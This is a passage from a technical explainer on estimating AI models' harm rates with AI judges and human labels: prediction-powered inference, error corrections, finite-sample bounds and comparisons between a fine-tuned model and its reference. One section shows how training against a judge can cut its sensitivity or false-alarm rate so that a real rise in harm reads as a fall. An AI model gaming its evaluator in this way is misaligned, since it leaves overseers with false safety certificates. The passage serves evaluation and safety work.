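Even without bounds, this improves on Rogan–Gladen because the first four terms include the direct count of harmful outputs. By the paper's variance formula, the standard error in the running example would be 0.44 points, the same as from about 1,500 random human labels alone. Prediction-powered estimators can reach the same precision in large samples. With the same budget, stratified sampling, from the previous section, has a smaller standard error of 0.32 points.

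The paper uses the calibration set to calculate a range for each error rate that contains the true value with 75% probability, assuming beforehand that all values are equally likely. In the running example, the sensitivity would have to lie between roughly 0.70 and 0.86, and the false-alarm rate between about 2.5% and 3.7%. The ranges widen when there are fewer labels.

These bounds add no new information about the judge, since the same human labels are already in the likelihood. They stabilize the estimate by keeping the error rates close to their calibration-set estimates. They are also often wrong. If each range has a 25% chance of missing the true error rate, at least one of the two will miss about 44% of the time. The paper accepts some bias to reduce variance and notes that its theory doesn't cover using the labels twice.

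On Jigsaw and SafeRLHF, the bounds reduced mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) by up to about 9% compared with the best unstratified methods, roughly the reduction that 10% more human labels would give. A stratified version, which sorts outputs into three groups by the judge's confidence and fits separate error rates in each, reduced the error by up to 23% on Jigsaw and 30% on SafeRLHF. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. With a simpler division of labels among the groups, the stratified version still had a clear advantage on SafeRLHF but a smaller one on Jigsaw.

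Bounds from outside the calibration set could help much more, because they would add information. In the running example, knowing both error rates exactly would reduce the standard error to 0.13 points. But a wrong bound leaves a bias that no amount of data removes. The paper's formula for small errors shows how large it would be here:

- If the developer fixes the false-alarm rate at 4% when it is really 3%, the estimated harm rate falls from 3% to about 1.8%.
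- If the developer fixes the sensitivity at 90% when it is really 80%, the estimate falls to about 2.6%.

A one-point error in the false-alarm rate biases the estimated harm rate 32 times as much as a one-point error in sensitivity, because there are 32 harmless outputs for every harmful one. Both mistakes in the list make the model look safer than it is. Adding more judge labels increases the bias because it gives more weight to the part of the calculation that uses the wrong rate.

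The method has also performed poorly when failures are rare. In one simulation with a true rate of 1%, a judge with 99% sensitivity and specificity, and 100 human labels, the estimates averaged 1.8%, but their mean squared error was 0.006, or a typical error of nearly 8 percentage points. Since the average was close to the truth, the large error suggests that a few of the 1,000 runs went badly wrong. Counting failures among the 100 human labels would have a typical error of about 1 point. At a true rate of 2%, again with 100 labels, the method did slightly better than counting.

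Constrained maximum likelihood also returns a single estimate without an upper confidence bound. The paper evaluates it by average squared error, which penalizes overstating and understating harm equally. To use it for a certificate, a developer would need to show separately that the estimate plus some margin falls below the true harm rate no more than 5% of the time.

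## Correcting a harm rate with prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judged rate using the judge's average error, which is how far the judge overstates or understates harm on outputs that people have also labelled. It doesn't require estimates of the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine predictions, for example of protein structures. A developer with 1,000 human labels and 50,000 judge labels is in a similar position.

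### Subtracting the judge's average error

Let $Y$ equal 1 when people label an output harmful, and let $f$ equal 1 when the judge flags it. With $n$ outputs that only the judge has labelled and $m$ outputs that carry both kinds of label, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(\tilde x_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f(x_j)-Y_j\big).$$

The first term is the judged rate, and the second is the judge's average error on the human-labelled outputs. Suppose the developer's 1,000 human-labelled outputs include 24 harmful ones that the judge flagged, 6 that it missed, and 29 false alarms. The judge flagged 53 outputs and people labelled 30 harmful, so the judge overstated the harm rate by 2.3 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judged rate of 5.31% gives a corrected rate of 3.0%.

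The estimate is unbiased:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}]&=\mathbb{E}[f(\tilde X)]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]+\mathbb{E}[Y]\\&=p-p+\theta=\theta.\end{aligned}$$

The two judged rates cancel because both sets of outputs are random draws from the same source. The proof doesn't depend on the judge's quality, so the judge's errors can vary with topic, length or style without biasing the result. Such errors can bias Rogan–Gladen when the calibration outputs come from a different source. The judge must still be fixed before anyone looks at the human labels.

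If the human-labelled outputs come from a different source, the cancellation fails. Suppose they come from a red-teaming set in which half the outputs are harmful, and the judge has the same error rates there as on ordinary outputs. The judge would flag 41.5% of that set, understating its harm rate by 8.5 points. PPI would add those 8.5 points to 5.31% and report a harm rate of 13.8%, while Rogan–Gladen would still give 3%. Human labels on the reference model's outputs would cause a smaller error, putting the fine-tuned model at 2.8%. Fiedler notes that PPI generally needs human labels on outputs from the model being evaluated.

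Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a version for data sets that differ only in how common each class is. They used it to count plankton in images from 2014 with labels from 2013, when plankton made up a different share of the particles. This version estimates how the classifier labels each true class and then inverts that relationship, so it is close to Rogan–Gladen and also assumes stable error rates.

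### Why the plain version can lose to counting

The variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}})=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{d-(p-\theta)^2}{m},$$

where $d$ is the share of outputs on which the judge and people disagree. In the running example $d$ is 3.51%, and the standard error comes to 0.60 percentage points. Counting the harmful outputs among the 1,000 human labels has a standard error of 0.54 points, so the 50,000 judge labels have made the estimate worse.

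A direct count is uncertain because the number of harmful outputs in the sample varies by chance. PPI removes most of that uncertainty for the harm that the judge catches, but it adds chance variation in false alarms, which are about as common as harm. If the human-labelled set contained 35 false alarms instead of 29, the PPI estimate would fall from 3.0% to 2.4%, even though people had found the same 30 harmful outputs.

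### Weighting the judge's labels

*PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the judge's labels a weight λ. For a harm rate, the estimate becomes

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\hat p-\hat p_{\text{cal}}),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the share of the human-labelled outputs that people called harmful, $\hat p_{\text{cal}}$ is the share of those same outputs that the judge flagged, and $\hat p$ is the judged rate in the large set. If the human-labelled sample happens to contain more flagged outputs than usual, it probably contains more harm than usual too, so the formula lowers the estimate. The difference in parentheses averages zero, so any λ chosen in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI.

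To find the best weight, write out the variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda)=\frac1m\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y)+\lambda^2\Big(1+\frac mn\Big)\mathrm{Var}(f)-2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)\right].$$

This is a parabola in λ. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1+m/n)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}=\frac{n}{n+m}\,(h_F-h_P),$$

where $h_F$ and $h_P$ are, as before, the harmful shares of flagged and passed outputs (45.2% and 0.63%), so λ* is about 0.44. One extra flagged output in the sample is worth a little under half a harmful output, because more than half of all flags are false alarms. Plain PPI counts each one as a whole harmful output. With a large judge-labelled set, it beats a direct count only when $h_F-h_P$ is above one half, which for rare harm means that more than about half of the judge's flags have to be right.

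The Rogan–Gladen estimate belongs to the same family. In the calibration set, the judged rate equals $(1-\hat q_0)+\hat J\,\bar Y$ exactly. Solving this for $1-\hat q_0$ and substituting the result into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives

$$\hat\theta_{\text{RG}}=\bar Y+\frac{1}{\hat J}\,(\hat p-\hat p_{\text{cal}}).$$

The methods therefore differ only in how much weight they put on the judge:

| Method | Weight λ | Standard error |
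|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.54 points |
| Tuned PPI | 0.44 | 0.44 points |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 0.60 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.30 | 0.76 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that plain PPI has a lower large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, provided the calibration set is a random sample and J is positive. The parabola's lowest point is at a weight below 1. Plain PPI uses a weight of 1, and Rogan–Gladen uses 1/J, which is above 1 for an imperfect judge, so Rogan–Gladen is further from the best weight.

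Feng and colleagues accept some loss of power in their test to get explicit estimates of the judge's error rates, which help a developer diagnose and choose a judge. That is a weak reason to use those rates for the final estimate, because the developer can calculate sensitivity and specificity from the calibration set for diagnosis, then use tuned PPI on the same labels to estimate the harm rate.

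### How many human labels a judge replaces

At the best weight, the variance simplifies to

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_{\lambda^*})=\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{m}\left(1-\frac{n}{n+m}\,\rho^2\right),$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. The fraction in front is the variance from human labels alone. With unlimited judge labels, using the judge is therefore like having $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many human labels. In the running example ρ² is 0.34, and the 1,000 human labels do the work of about 1,510. Even a million judge labels would raise this only to about 1,520.

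For yes-or-no labels, the squared correlation has a convenient form:

$$\rho^2=J\,(h_F-h_P).$$

A judge needs a high J and flags that are usually right. The next table applies the formulas to the four judges from the Rogan–Gladen comparison, assuming a true harm rate of 3%.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | ρ² | Standard error, plain PPI | Standard error, tuned PPI | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
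| 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.60 points | 0.44 points | 1,510 |
| 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.46 | 0.40 points | 0.40 points | 1,820 |
| 0.80 | 0.999 | 0.76 | 0.27 points | 0.27 points | 3,970 |
| 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 1.16 points | 0.50 points | 1,140 |

The last judge has the highest J of the four but saves the fewest labels, because only 16% of its flags are correct. With plain PPI, using this judge would give a standard error more than twice that of a direct count. Tuning turns this loss into a small gain over the direct count, which is the main practical reason to tune.

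Arawjo's rules of thumb, based on simulations, are that a judge is worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. At those thresholds, the precision gained from the judge is equivalent to having at most 67% and 25% more human labels, respectively. The judge in the running example falls between them, at 50%. Whether that gain is worthwhile depends on what human labels cost, and 500 careful harm labels can cost far more than 50,000 calls to a judge.

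Angelopoulos and colleagues found a similar reduction in the true labels they needed when they applied PPI to census data. They needed 5,569 labels instead of 6,653 to detect an effect of income on private health insurance, and 177 instead of 282 to detect a relationship between age and income.

A judge's agreement with people is a poor guide to these savings. If a model has a 3% harm rate, a judge that flags a random 3% of outputs without reading them gets the rate exactly right and agrees with people on 94.2% of outputs, but its ρ² is zero. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that an unbiased judge can have any agreement rate from 50% up to but not including 100% and still save nothing.

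### The efficient estimator

Chen and colleagues ask how precise any estimator could be, given random human labels and judge verdicts on everything. The best one replaces each judge label with the probability that an output with that label is harmful. For yes-or-no verdicts, this leads to the same formula as the stratified human mean, $w_F\hat h_F+w_P\hat h_P$, with the human labels coming from a simple random sample. With the counts given earlier,

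$$0.0531\times\frac{24}{53}+0.9469\times\frac{6}{947}=3.0\%.$$

Tuned PPI matches this estimator in large samples. The verdict has only two possible values, and a straight line can pass through any two points, so a single weight λ is enough to represent both probabilities. Unconstrained maximum likelihood reaches the same precision, so changing the formula can't improve on 0.44 points with these labels. To do better, the developer would have to change which outputs people label. Stratified labelling does this and reaches 0.32 points on the same budget.

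Chen and colleagues simulated datasets of 2,000 outputs, of which 20, 100 or 200 had human labels. They varied the true rate from 10% to 90% and set the judge's sensitivity and specificity between 0.6 and 0.8. When the judge's two error rates were equal, tuned PPI and the efficient estimator gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI. For the worst judge, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from tuned PPI and the efficient estimator. All the corrected methods gave intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should, though Rogan–Gladen coverage was often above its target when there were few labels. The simulations included no true rates below 10%, so they don't test the methods on rare harm.

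Chen and colleagues also used human votes from Chatbot Arena on Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They kept the human votes for a random tenth of each data set, or 41 to 49 votes, and repeated the split 1,000 times. The 90% intervals had these average widths, where 1 would cover every possible win rate:

| Method | Average interval width |
|---|---|
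| Tuned PPI, efficient estimator, maximum likelihood | 0.27–0.30 |
| Plain PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

The ranking matches the theory's prediction, but the comparison leaves out estimates from human votes alone. By the textbook formula, 41 to 49 votes give a 90% interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide when the win rate is near one half, so the judges seem to have contributed nothing here. Their low values of J explain this, since they ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, which puts ρ² between about 0.02 and 0.22. The experiment is good evidence for preferring tuned PPI to Rogan–Gladen, but it gives no support for using a weak judge at all.

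### Using scores instead of verdicts

Many judges produce a probability or a cost, and turning it into a yes-or-no verdict discards information. Suppose the judge in the running example also reports whether it is confident. It is confident in 1,000 of its 2,655 flags, and 900 of those outputs are harmful. Of the 1,655 outputs with doubtful flags, 300 are harmful. The judge still flags 1,200 harmful outputs and misses 300.

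The developer can now assign 0.90 to a confident flag, 0.18 to a doubtful one and 0.006 to a pass. The squared correlation with human labels rises from 0.34 to 0.56. The standard error falls from 0.44 to 0.36 points, and the 1,000 human labels now give the same precision as about 2,240 used alone. Most of the improvement comes from giving doubtful flags less weight than confident ones.

Putting a single weight on the raw score may not give the narrowest interval, because it assumes that each extra unit of score adds the same amount of harm. There is no reason to expect this of costs from a cost model. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that gave ratings of 1, 2 or 3, and varied the true average quality at the top rating from 3 to 9. At 3, where the relationship is a straight line, plain PPI, tuned PPI and more flexible methods were equally precise. As the top value rose, all of them kept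 valid intervals, but methods that estimated a separate average for each rating, or fitted a curve, had clearly narrower intervals than tuned PPI.

With 30 harmful outputs in the calibration set, the developer can fit only a crude curve from score to probability. It would be better to fit the curve on the older labels used to tune the judge, then freeze the curve and the judge together. The curve may be somewhat wrong for the new model. That would make the estimate less precise but not biased, because PPI measures the converted score's average error on fresh labels, as it does for any other prediction.

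### Why a judge rarely more than doubles the labels

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many human labels any such correction can save. In their setup, a good output scores 1, and for harm a good output is a safe one. If the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's outputs are safe, then ρ² is at most 0.5. The correction can then at most double the effective number of human labels, however many outputs the judge labels.

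The running example meets this condition, because the judge agrees with people on 96.5% of outputs and 97% of outputs are safe. Dorner and colleagues' proof works through every possible maximum of ρ², but for a judge with positive J the formula above gives a shorter argument. If agreement is no higher than the safe rate, then disagreements are at least as common as harm:

$$\text{false alarms}+\text{missed harm}\;\ge\;\text{caught harm}+\text{missed harm}.$$

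False alarms are then at least as common as caught harm, so at most half of the flags are right ($h_F\le\tfrac12$). Since $J$ is at most 1, $\rho^2=J(h_F-h_P)$ can't exceed one half.

Dorner and colleagues were considering new models that are better than the judge at the task, such as answering exam questions. For harm, the condition depends more on how rare harmful outputs are than on ability. If a judge agrees with people on 99% of outputs, the limit does not apply when 3% of outputs are harmful, but it does when 0.5% are, even if the judge is far more capable than the model it grades. As a model becomes safer, a judge must agree with people more often to be worth more than doubling the human labels.

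The limit rises gradually as the judge improves. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε below 1, the limit is 2/ε. A judge that disagrees with people on 1.5% of outputs, half the harm rate in the example, could therefore multiply the effective number of human labels by at most four.

A similar limit of two applies when a tuned PPI estimate uses graded scores. To apply it, one converts each score to a calibrated probability and averages the probability given to the correct label. In the three-level example this average is 97.5%, just above the 97% safe rate, which is why that judge could slightly more than double the effective number of labels.

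The proof for yes-or-no verdicts covers unbiased estimators that use only the labels, when people label outputs chosen uniformly at random. It does not cover stratified labelling, which can therefore match about 2,800 random human labels in the running example.

In the experiments, judges usually fell short of even a factor of two. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the best possible saving with yes-or-no judging was below two for every pair of models except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using Llama-3.1-405B's answer probabilities instead of its single best answer consistently increased the saving, but the factor was still below two when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5. The models date from 2024, and the tests measured accuracy and preference, not harm. But the theorem applies to any generation of model, so the same limit applies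 to a current judge whenever its agreement is below the safe rate.

### When few of the labelled outputs are harmful

A certificate needs an upper bound, and the usual one adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimate. With tuned PPI in the running example, this gives

$$3.0\%+1.645\times0.44\%=3.7\%,$$

compared with 3.9% from the same approximation on human labels alone and 4.05% from the exact bound. The developer would certify the model against a 4% limit roughly 70% of the time, instead of a little less than half the time with the exact test on human labels.

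This bound assumes that the estimate is approximately normal, which causes little error in this example. A standard correction for skewness puts the risk of false certification at the 4% limit near 6%, instead of the intended 5%. The developer also has to estimate λ from the calibration set, and the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 0.31 to 0.58. Both ends of that range give a standard error of about 0.45 points, barely above the minimum, because the variance is a quadratic function of λ and changes little near its lowest point.

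With fewer labels, the estimated weight becomes much less reliable. A hundred human labels would include about five flagged outputs, so the estimated share of those that are harmful could be almost anything. Arawjo's software package for analyzing AI evaluations, evalstats, pulls the estimated weight toward a more stable target and accounts for the weight's sampling error. It does not report statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo chose that cutoff partly because, in simulations, false positives were hardest to control without losing power at around 15 labels. Both 15 labels and the 30 per condition that Arawjo recommends are far too few for rare harm.

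As with Feng and colleagues' test, the normal bound fails more seriously when the judge makes no mistakes on the calibration set. Suppose a model has a harm rate of 0.4%, and the judge catches half the harm and never raises a false alarm. Missed harm then makes up 0.2% of outputs, and a calibration set of 1,000 human-labeled outputs will contain none of it 13.5% of the time. When that happens, plain PPI has no error to correct, so its estimate is near 0.2% and its upper bound is about 0.23%. A developer with a 0.3% limit would therefore falsely certify this model about 13.5% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. Tuning wouldn't help, because the estimated weight is close to 1 when the judge looks perfect.

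Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, has the same problem. If the human-labelled sample contains no missed harm, neither will any resample of it. Fiedler uses the bootstrap throughout for intervals on judge-based accuracy estimates, where errors are common. Arawjo warns against it for evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also give versions of PPI that are valid at any sample size. The developer splits the allowed error probability between two confidence intervals, one for the judged rate and one for the judge's average error, and then combines the intervals. This requires only that the judge's labels and errors have known limits. Labels lie between 0 and 1, and the error on one output lies between −1 and 1.

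How useful the result is depends on the inequality behind the intervals. Hoeffding's inequality allows for errors of −1 and 1 being common, when nearly all of them are 0. In the running example, with four-fifths of the 5% going to the judge's average error, it gives an upper bound of about 12%. The developer can do better by counting false alarms and missed harm separately and calculating an exact binomial bound for each:

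$$\theta\le p_U-a_L+b_U,$$

where $a_L$ is a lower bound on the share of outputs that are false alarms and $b_U$ is an upper bound on the share that are missed harm. With 1% of the error probability for $p_U$ and 2% for each of the others, the result is about 5.0%. This is a valid bound, but it is still looser than the 4.05% from human labels alone.

For their own finite-sample intervals, Angelopoulos and colleagues choose a method that adapts to how much the data actually vary. It works like a series of bets, and a developer can apply the same idea directly to a harm limit α. The developer pairs each human-labelled output with 50 others that only the judge has labelled, and calculates

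$$\varphi_j=Y_j+\lambda\big(\bar f_j-f(x_j)\big),$$

where $\bar f_j$ is the share of those 50 that the judge flagged. Each $\varphi_j$ averages exactly θ, for the same reason that PPI is unbiased. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, after each human label, multiplies it by

$$1+b\,(\alpha-\varphi_j).$$

The bet size $b$ must be small enough that the stake can never become negative, and the developer must set both $b$ and λ before seeing the output's labels. If the model's harm rate is at or above α, each multiplier averages at most 1, so the stake is not expected to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. Statisticians call a stake of this kind an e-value. If it reaches 20, the developer can certify the model with a 5% risk of error. This guarantee requires no normal approximation and holds however few harmful outputs the sample contains.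 It also holds if the developer checks the stake after every label and stops as soon as it reaches 20, whereas repeated checking of this kind would invalidate an ordinary confidence bound.

With well-chosen bets, certifying the running example's model against a 4% limit would typically take about 1,350 human labels, compared with about 2,100 for the same betting method without the judge. With only 1,000 human labels and no judge, the exact binomial test passes the model almost half the time. In this example, then, strict validity and the freedom to stop early require more extra labels than the judge saves.

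## Testing that a fine-tuned model is no more harmful than its reference

In the running example, the fine-tuned model's harm rate is one percentage point higher than its reference's, so a certificate that it is no more harmful would be false. Such a certificate depends on the difference between the two harm rates, and a judge error that hardly matters for either rate alone can be larger than that difference.

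Let $\theta_N$ and $\theta_R$ be the harm rates of the new model and the reference, and let $\Delta=\theta_N-\theta_R$. The developer picks a margin $M$, the largest increase in harm it will accept, and calculates an upper confidence bound on $\Delta$. The new model passes if the bound is at most $M$.

Both models should answer the same randomly drawn prompts, because with separate sets one model might get more dangerous prompts by chance. When the models share prompts, any prompt on which both give harmful answers cancels out of the difference in harm rates, $\Delta$. For $n$ prompts with perfect labels, the variance of the estimated difference is $(u-\Delta^2)/n$, where $u$ is the share of prompts on which exactly one model gives a harmful answer.

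### When the judge's error rates are equal

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models' outputs, its false-alarm rate cancels when the developer subtracts one judged rate from the other:

$$p_N-p_R=J\,\Delta.$$

In the running example this is 5.31% − 4.54% = 0.77 points, while the true difference is one point. The judged difference is too small, but its sign is right whenever J is positive. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes the same shrinkage toward zero in clinical trials. Shrinkage also makes real differences harder to detect. According to *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, the smallest difference a trial could detect would rise from 5.4 points with perfect outcome labels to just under 10 points with labels from an automated classifier with 80% sensitivity and specificity.

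With a zero margin, shrinkage does not cause extra false certificates. Two equally harmful models have equal judged rates, so the test still wrongly passes a model at the intended rate. A positive margin makes false certificates more likely, because the shrunken difference is more likely to fall within it. Suppose the judge labels 50,000 outputs from each model and the developer applies a margin $M$ of one point to the raw judged rates. A model that is truly one point worse should pass 5% of the time, but it passes about half the time, and more judge labels push that rate toward 100%. The developer should instead compare the judged difference with $JM$, here 0.77 points, which requires knowing $J$.

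*A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* describes an extreme case in which an assessor can make a worse treatment look acceptable by reporting similar outcomes for every patient, even without knowing who received which treatment. A judge with J = 0 makes a harmful model look acceptable in the same way.

False positives distort risk ratios much more than risk differences. Grint, White and colleagues (2026) simulated vaccine trials in *Imprecision in tuberculosis infection outcomes*. The true infection risk was 2.5% with the new vaccine and 2% with the old one, and the trials were meant to reject any vaccine that was at least 25% worse. With a perfect infection test, they wrongly accepted the new vaccine about 2% of the time. With a test that had 95% sensitivity and specificity, they accepted it 96.8% of the time, because false positives raised the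 observed risks to 7.3% and 6.8%, a ratio of only 1.07. Lowering sensitivity to 95% while keeping specificity perfect did not cause this problem.

In the running example, a 50% rise in harm appears as a 17% rise in the judged rate. If the developer allowed a rise of up to 25% and used 50,000 raw judge labels per model, the fine-tuned model would pass about 77% of the time.

### How a rise in harm can look like a fall

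Now let the judge's error rates differ between the models. Write $f=1-q_0$ for the false-alarm rate, and let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_f$ be the changes in sensitivity and false-alarm rate from the reference to the new model. The new model's judged rate is

$$p_N=\theta_N(q_{1,R}+\delta_1)+(1-\theta_N)(f_R+\delta_f).$$

Subtracting the reference's judged rate, $p_R=f_R+J_R\theta_R$, gives

$$p_N-p_R=J_R\,\Delta+\theta_N\,\delta_1+(1-\theta_N)\,\delta_f.$$

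The last two terms have nothing to do with whether harm has increased. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 on the reference's outputs but only 0.40 on the fine-tuned model's, as might happen after training against that judge. Then

$$p_N-p_R=0.77-0.03\times40=-0.43\ \text{points}.$$

The true harm rate rose from 2% for the reference to 3% for the fine-tuned model, but the judged rate fell from 4.54% to 4.11%. With 50,000 judge labels per model, the 95% upper bound on the judged difference is about −0.2 points. The developer would certify, with apparent confidence, that fine-tuning had made the model safer.

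A smaller change is enough to hide the rise. The judged difference reaches zero when sensitivity on the new model falls to 54%, or when the false-alarm rate falls from 3% to 2.2% with sensitivity unchanged. The second change is easy to overlook, and training could well produce it, since a penalty on flagged outputs discourages harmless outputs that are flagged by mistake as well as harmful ones.

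A judge's error rates can also differ between models that nobody trained against it. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared three AI judges with software tests on 250 programming tasks attempted by 35 versions of a coding agent. If we count a failed task as a harmful output, the judges' median sensitivities were about 34%, 34% and 60%. The 60% is for GPT-6 Sol, which caught between 31% and 98% of failures, depending on the agent. On the same tasks, the judges accepted failures from the more successful half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failures from the other half.

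Some of those accepted failures may have been correct solutions that the tests wrongly rejected. Another AI model, shown the maintainers' solutions, disputed 23% of the accepted failures it reviewed. It did not dispute them more often for better agents, so test errors probably don't explain the pattern. But the study measured task success, and a judge of harm may not behave the same way.

On the coding tasks, Li found no case where a judge confidently preferred the worse of two successive versions. The more common error was overconfidence. In 8 of 60 comparisons, the judge's labels showed a significant improvement that the software tests could not establish.

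A confident reversal did occur on customer-service tasks, where a benchmark checks whether the agent leaves a database in the right state. By that check, GPT-4o's success rate on retail attempts was 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put it 17.8 points higher, with an interval from 11.8 to 24.1. The benchmark's written policy forbids agents to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o did so far less often. The database check doesn't cover the rule, but GPT-6 Sol cited it in nearly a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations.

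GPT-6 Sol may have been right under the written policy. The reversal happened because the judge's standard differed from the benchmark's and only one agent had a particular habit. Fine-tuning often changes such habits, like how many warnings a model adds, and a judge may count them for or against a model regardless of harm.

Adding judges sometimes helps. Three of Li's methods for combining four judges gave the right order on the customer-service tasks, because the judges' errors partly cancelled. But in *GAUGE* (2026), which ranked nearly equal agents, the average of four judges misordered 27 of 87 pairs, as many as the best single judge. Leaving pairs unranked when their scores differed by no more than sampling noise cut the error rate from 31% to about 15% of the pairs ranked, which is still too high for a certificate.

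### Why the reference's error rates cannot correct the new model

A developer often has human labels on the reference's outputs from an earlier release, so it is tempting to reuse them. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to both models with the reference's error rates gives

$$\hat\theta_N=\frac{0.0411-0.03}{0.77}=1.4\%,\qquad \hat\theta_R=\frac{0.0454-0.03}{0.77}=2.0\%.$$

The fine-tuned model still looks safer. The false-alarm rate cancels again, so the corrected difference is just the judged difference divided by $J_R$, and dividing by a positive number cannot change its sign. The error in the difference is

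$$\frac{\theta_N\,\delta_1+(1-\theta_N)\,\delta_f}{J_R}.$$

Here the error after correction is −1.56 points, slightly worse than the −1.43 points before correction. With sensitivity measured on the fine-tuned model's own outputs, J is 0.37 and the corrected rate is (4.11% − 3%)/0.37 = 3%. Calibrating separately for each model therefore recovers the true rates of 3% and 2%.

Fiedler shows that any method that carries calibration from one model to another must divide by J. Suppose tuned PPI is used this way, adding λ times the judged difference to the reference's human-labelled rate. If the judge's error rates are the same on both models, the judged difference is $J\Delta$, so the estimate is right only when λ = 1/J, the weight that Rogan–Gladen uses. Tuned PPI usually has the advantage of giving a poor judge a small weight, but this requires human labels on the new model.

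In Fiedler's simulations, two models differed in accuracy by 5 points, and the judge's J was 0.3 on one of them. The error of the shared correction grew as J on the other model rose. When the gap in J reached 0.3, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw labels, and its intervals contained the truth less often. Tuned PPI with labels on both models stayed reliable.

The real-data test used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, to compare Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer. On biology questions its J was 0.094 for Gemma and 0.382 for Qwen. Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate:

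| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned PPI, labels on both models | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong answer much worse. Separate Rogan–Gladen correction avoided this confident error, but its interval was too wide to be useful. Tuned PPI used no more true labels in total than the shared correction and got the sign right, but its estimate was three times too high and its interval narrowly missed the true value. Chance may explain these errors, since tuned PPI relies almost entirely on the labelled questions when the judge is this weak, and a second judge that used the same questions gave a similar overestimate.

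This case measured accuracy, not harm. Both models answered more than 70% of the questions correctly, so a change in the judge's sensitivity to correct answers mattered more than a change in its specificity. A change in specificity matters far more when the judge is labeling harm and harm is rare.

Li's coding comparisons show the same problem on a larger scale. Correcting a new version's results with the old version's error rates was less accurate than using the raw judge labels in 59 of 60 cases, and it raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points, a factor of 5.2. Part of that increase is noise, because the correction still raised the error by a factor of about 1.7 in simulations where the judge's error rates didn't depend on the agent. The judges were also weak, with a typical J of only 0.19 to 0.38. With a better judge, the correction would amplify errors less, but it could still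 give the wrong sign.

Comparing models from different developers may add another mismatch. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the judge's own provider, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The paper recommends calibrating each model-judge pair on true labels.

### Estimating the difference from both models' outputs

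The remedy is to have people label outputs from both models. The developer draws random prompts, samples one answer from each model, and has the judge label all of them. For a random subset of prompts, people label both answers without knowing which model wrote which. Li recommends applying tuned PPI directly to the differences:

$$\hat\Delta=\bar D+\lambda\,(\bar G-\bar G_{\text{cal}}).$$

For each prompt, $D$ is the human label on the new model's answer minus the human label on the reference model's answer, so it equals 1, 0 or −1. $G$ is the same difference in the judge's labels. $\bar D$ and $\bar G_{\text{cal}}$ are averages over the human-labelled prompts, and $\bar G$ is the average over the prompts that only the judge has labelled. As with a single rate, any λ chosen in advance gives an unbiased estimate, however much the judge's errors differ between the models. The upper bound should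 be calculated from how much these differences vary between prompts, which accounts for harm that the two models share.

A stratified estimate of each model's harm rate also works. The developer then subtracts one estimate from the other and, if the samples are independent, adds their variances.

The judge saves fewer labels in a paired comparison than in estimating a single rate, because pairing already removes the harm the two models share, which is often the part the judge could have helped predict. Li finds that if the judge's errors on the two answers are unrelated, its benefit shrinks by a factor of $1-r$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' outcomes on the same prompts. With 80 coding tasks labelled for both versions, tuned PPI narrowed the interval by only about 5% compared with using the true labels alone, and plain PPI widened it by a third. Labelling mainly the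 tasks where the judge gave the two versions different verdicts did no better than sampling at random, though failures were far more common in these tasks than harm is in ordinary traffic.

The same human labels show whether the judge's quality differs between the models. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and a confidence interval for the difference. A difference clearly different from zero rules out shared calibration, but an interval that includes zero doesn't justify it. On MMLU-Pro mathematics questions, the interval ran from −0.25 to +0.02, yet shared calibration put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically equal.

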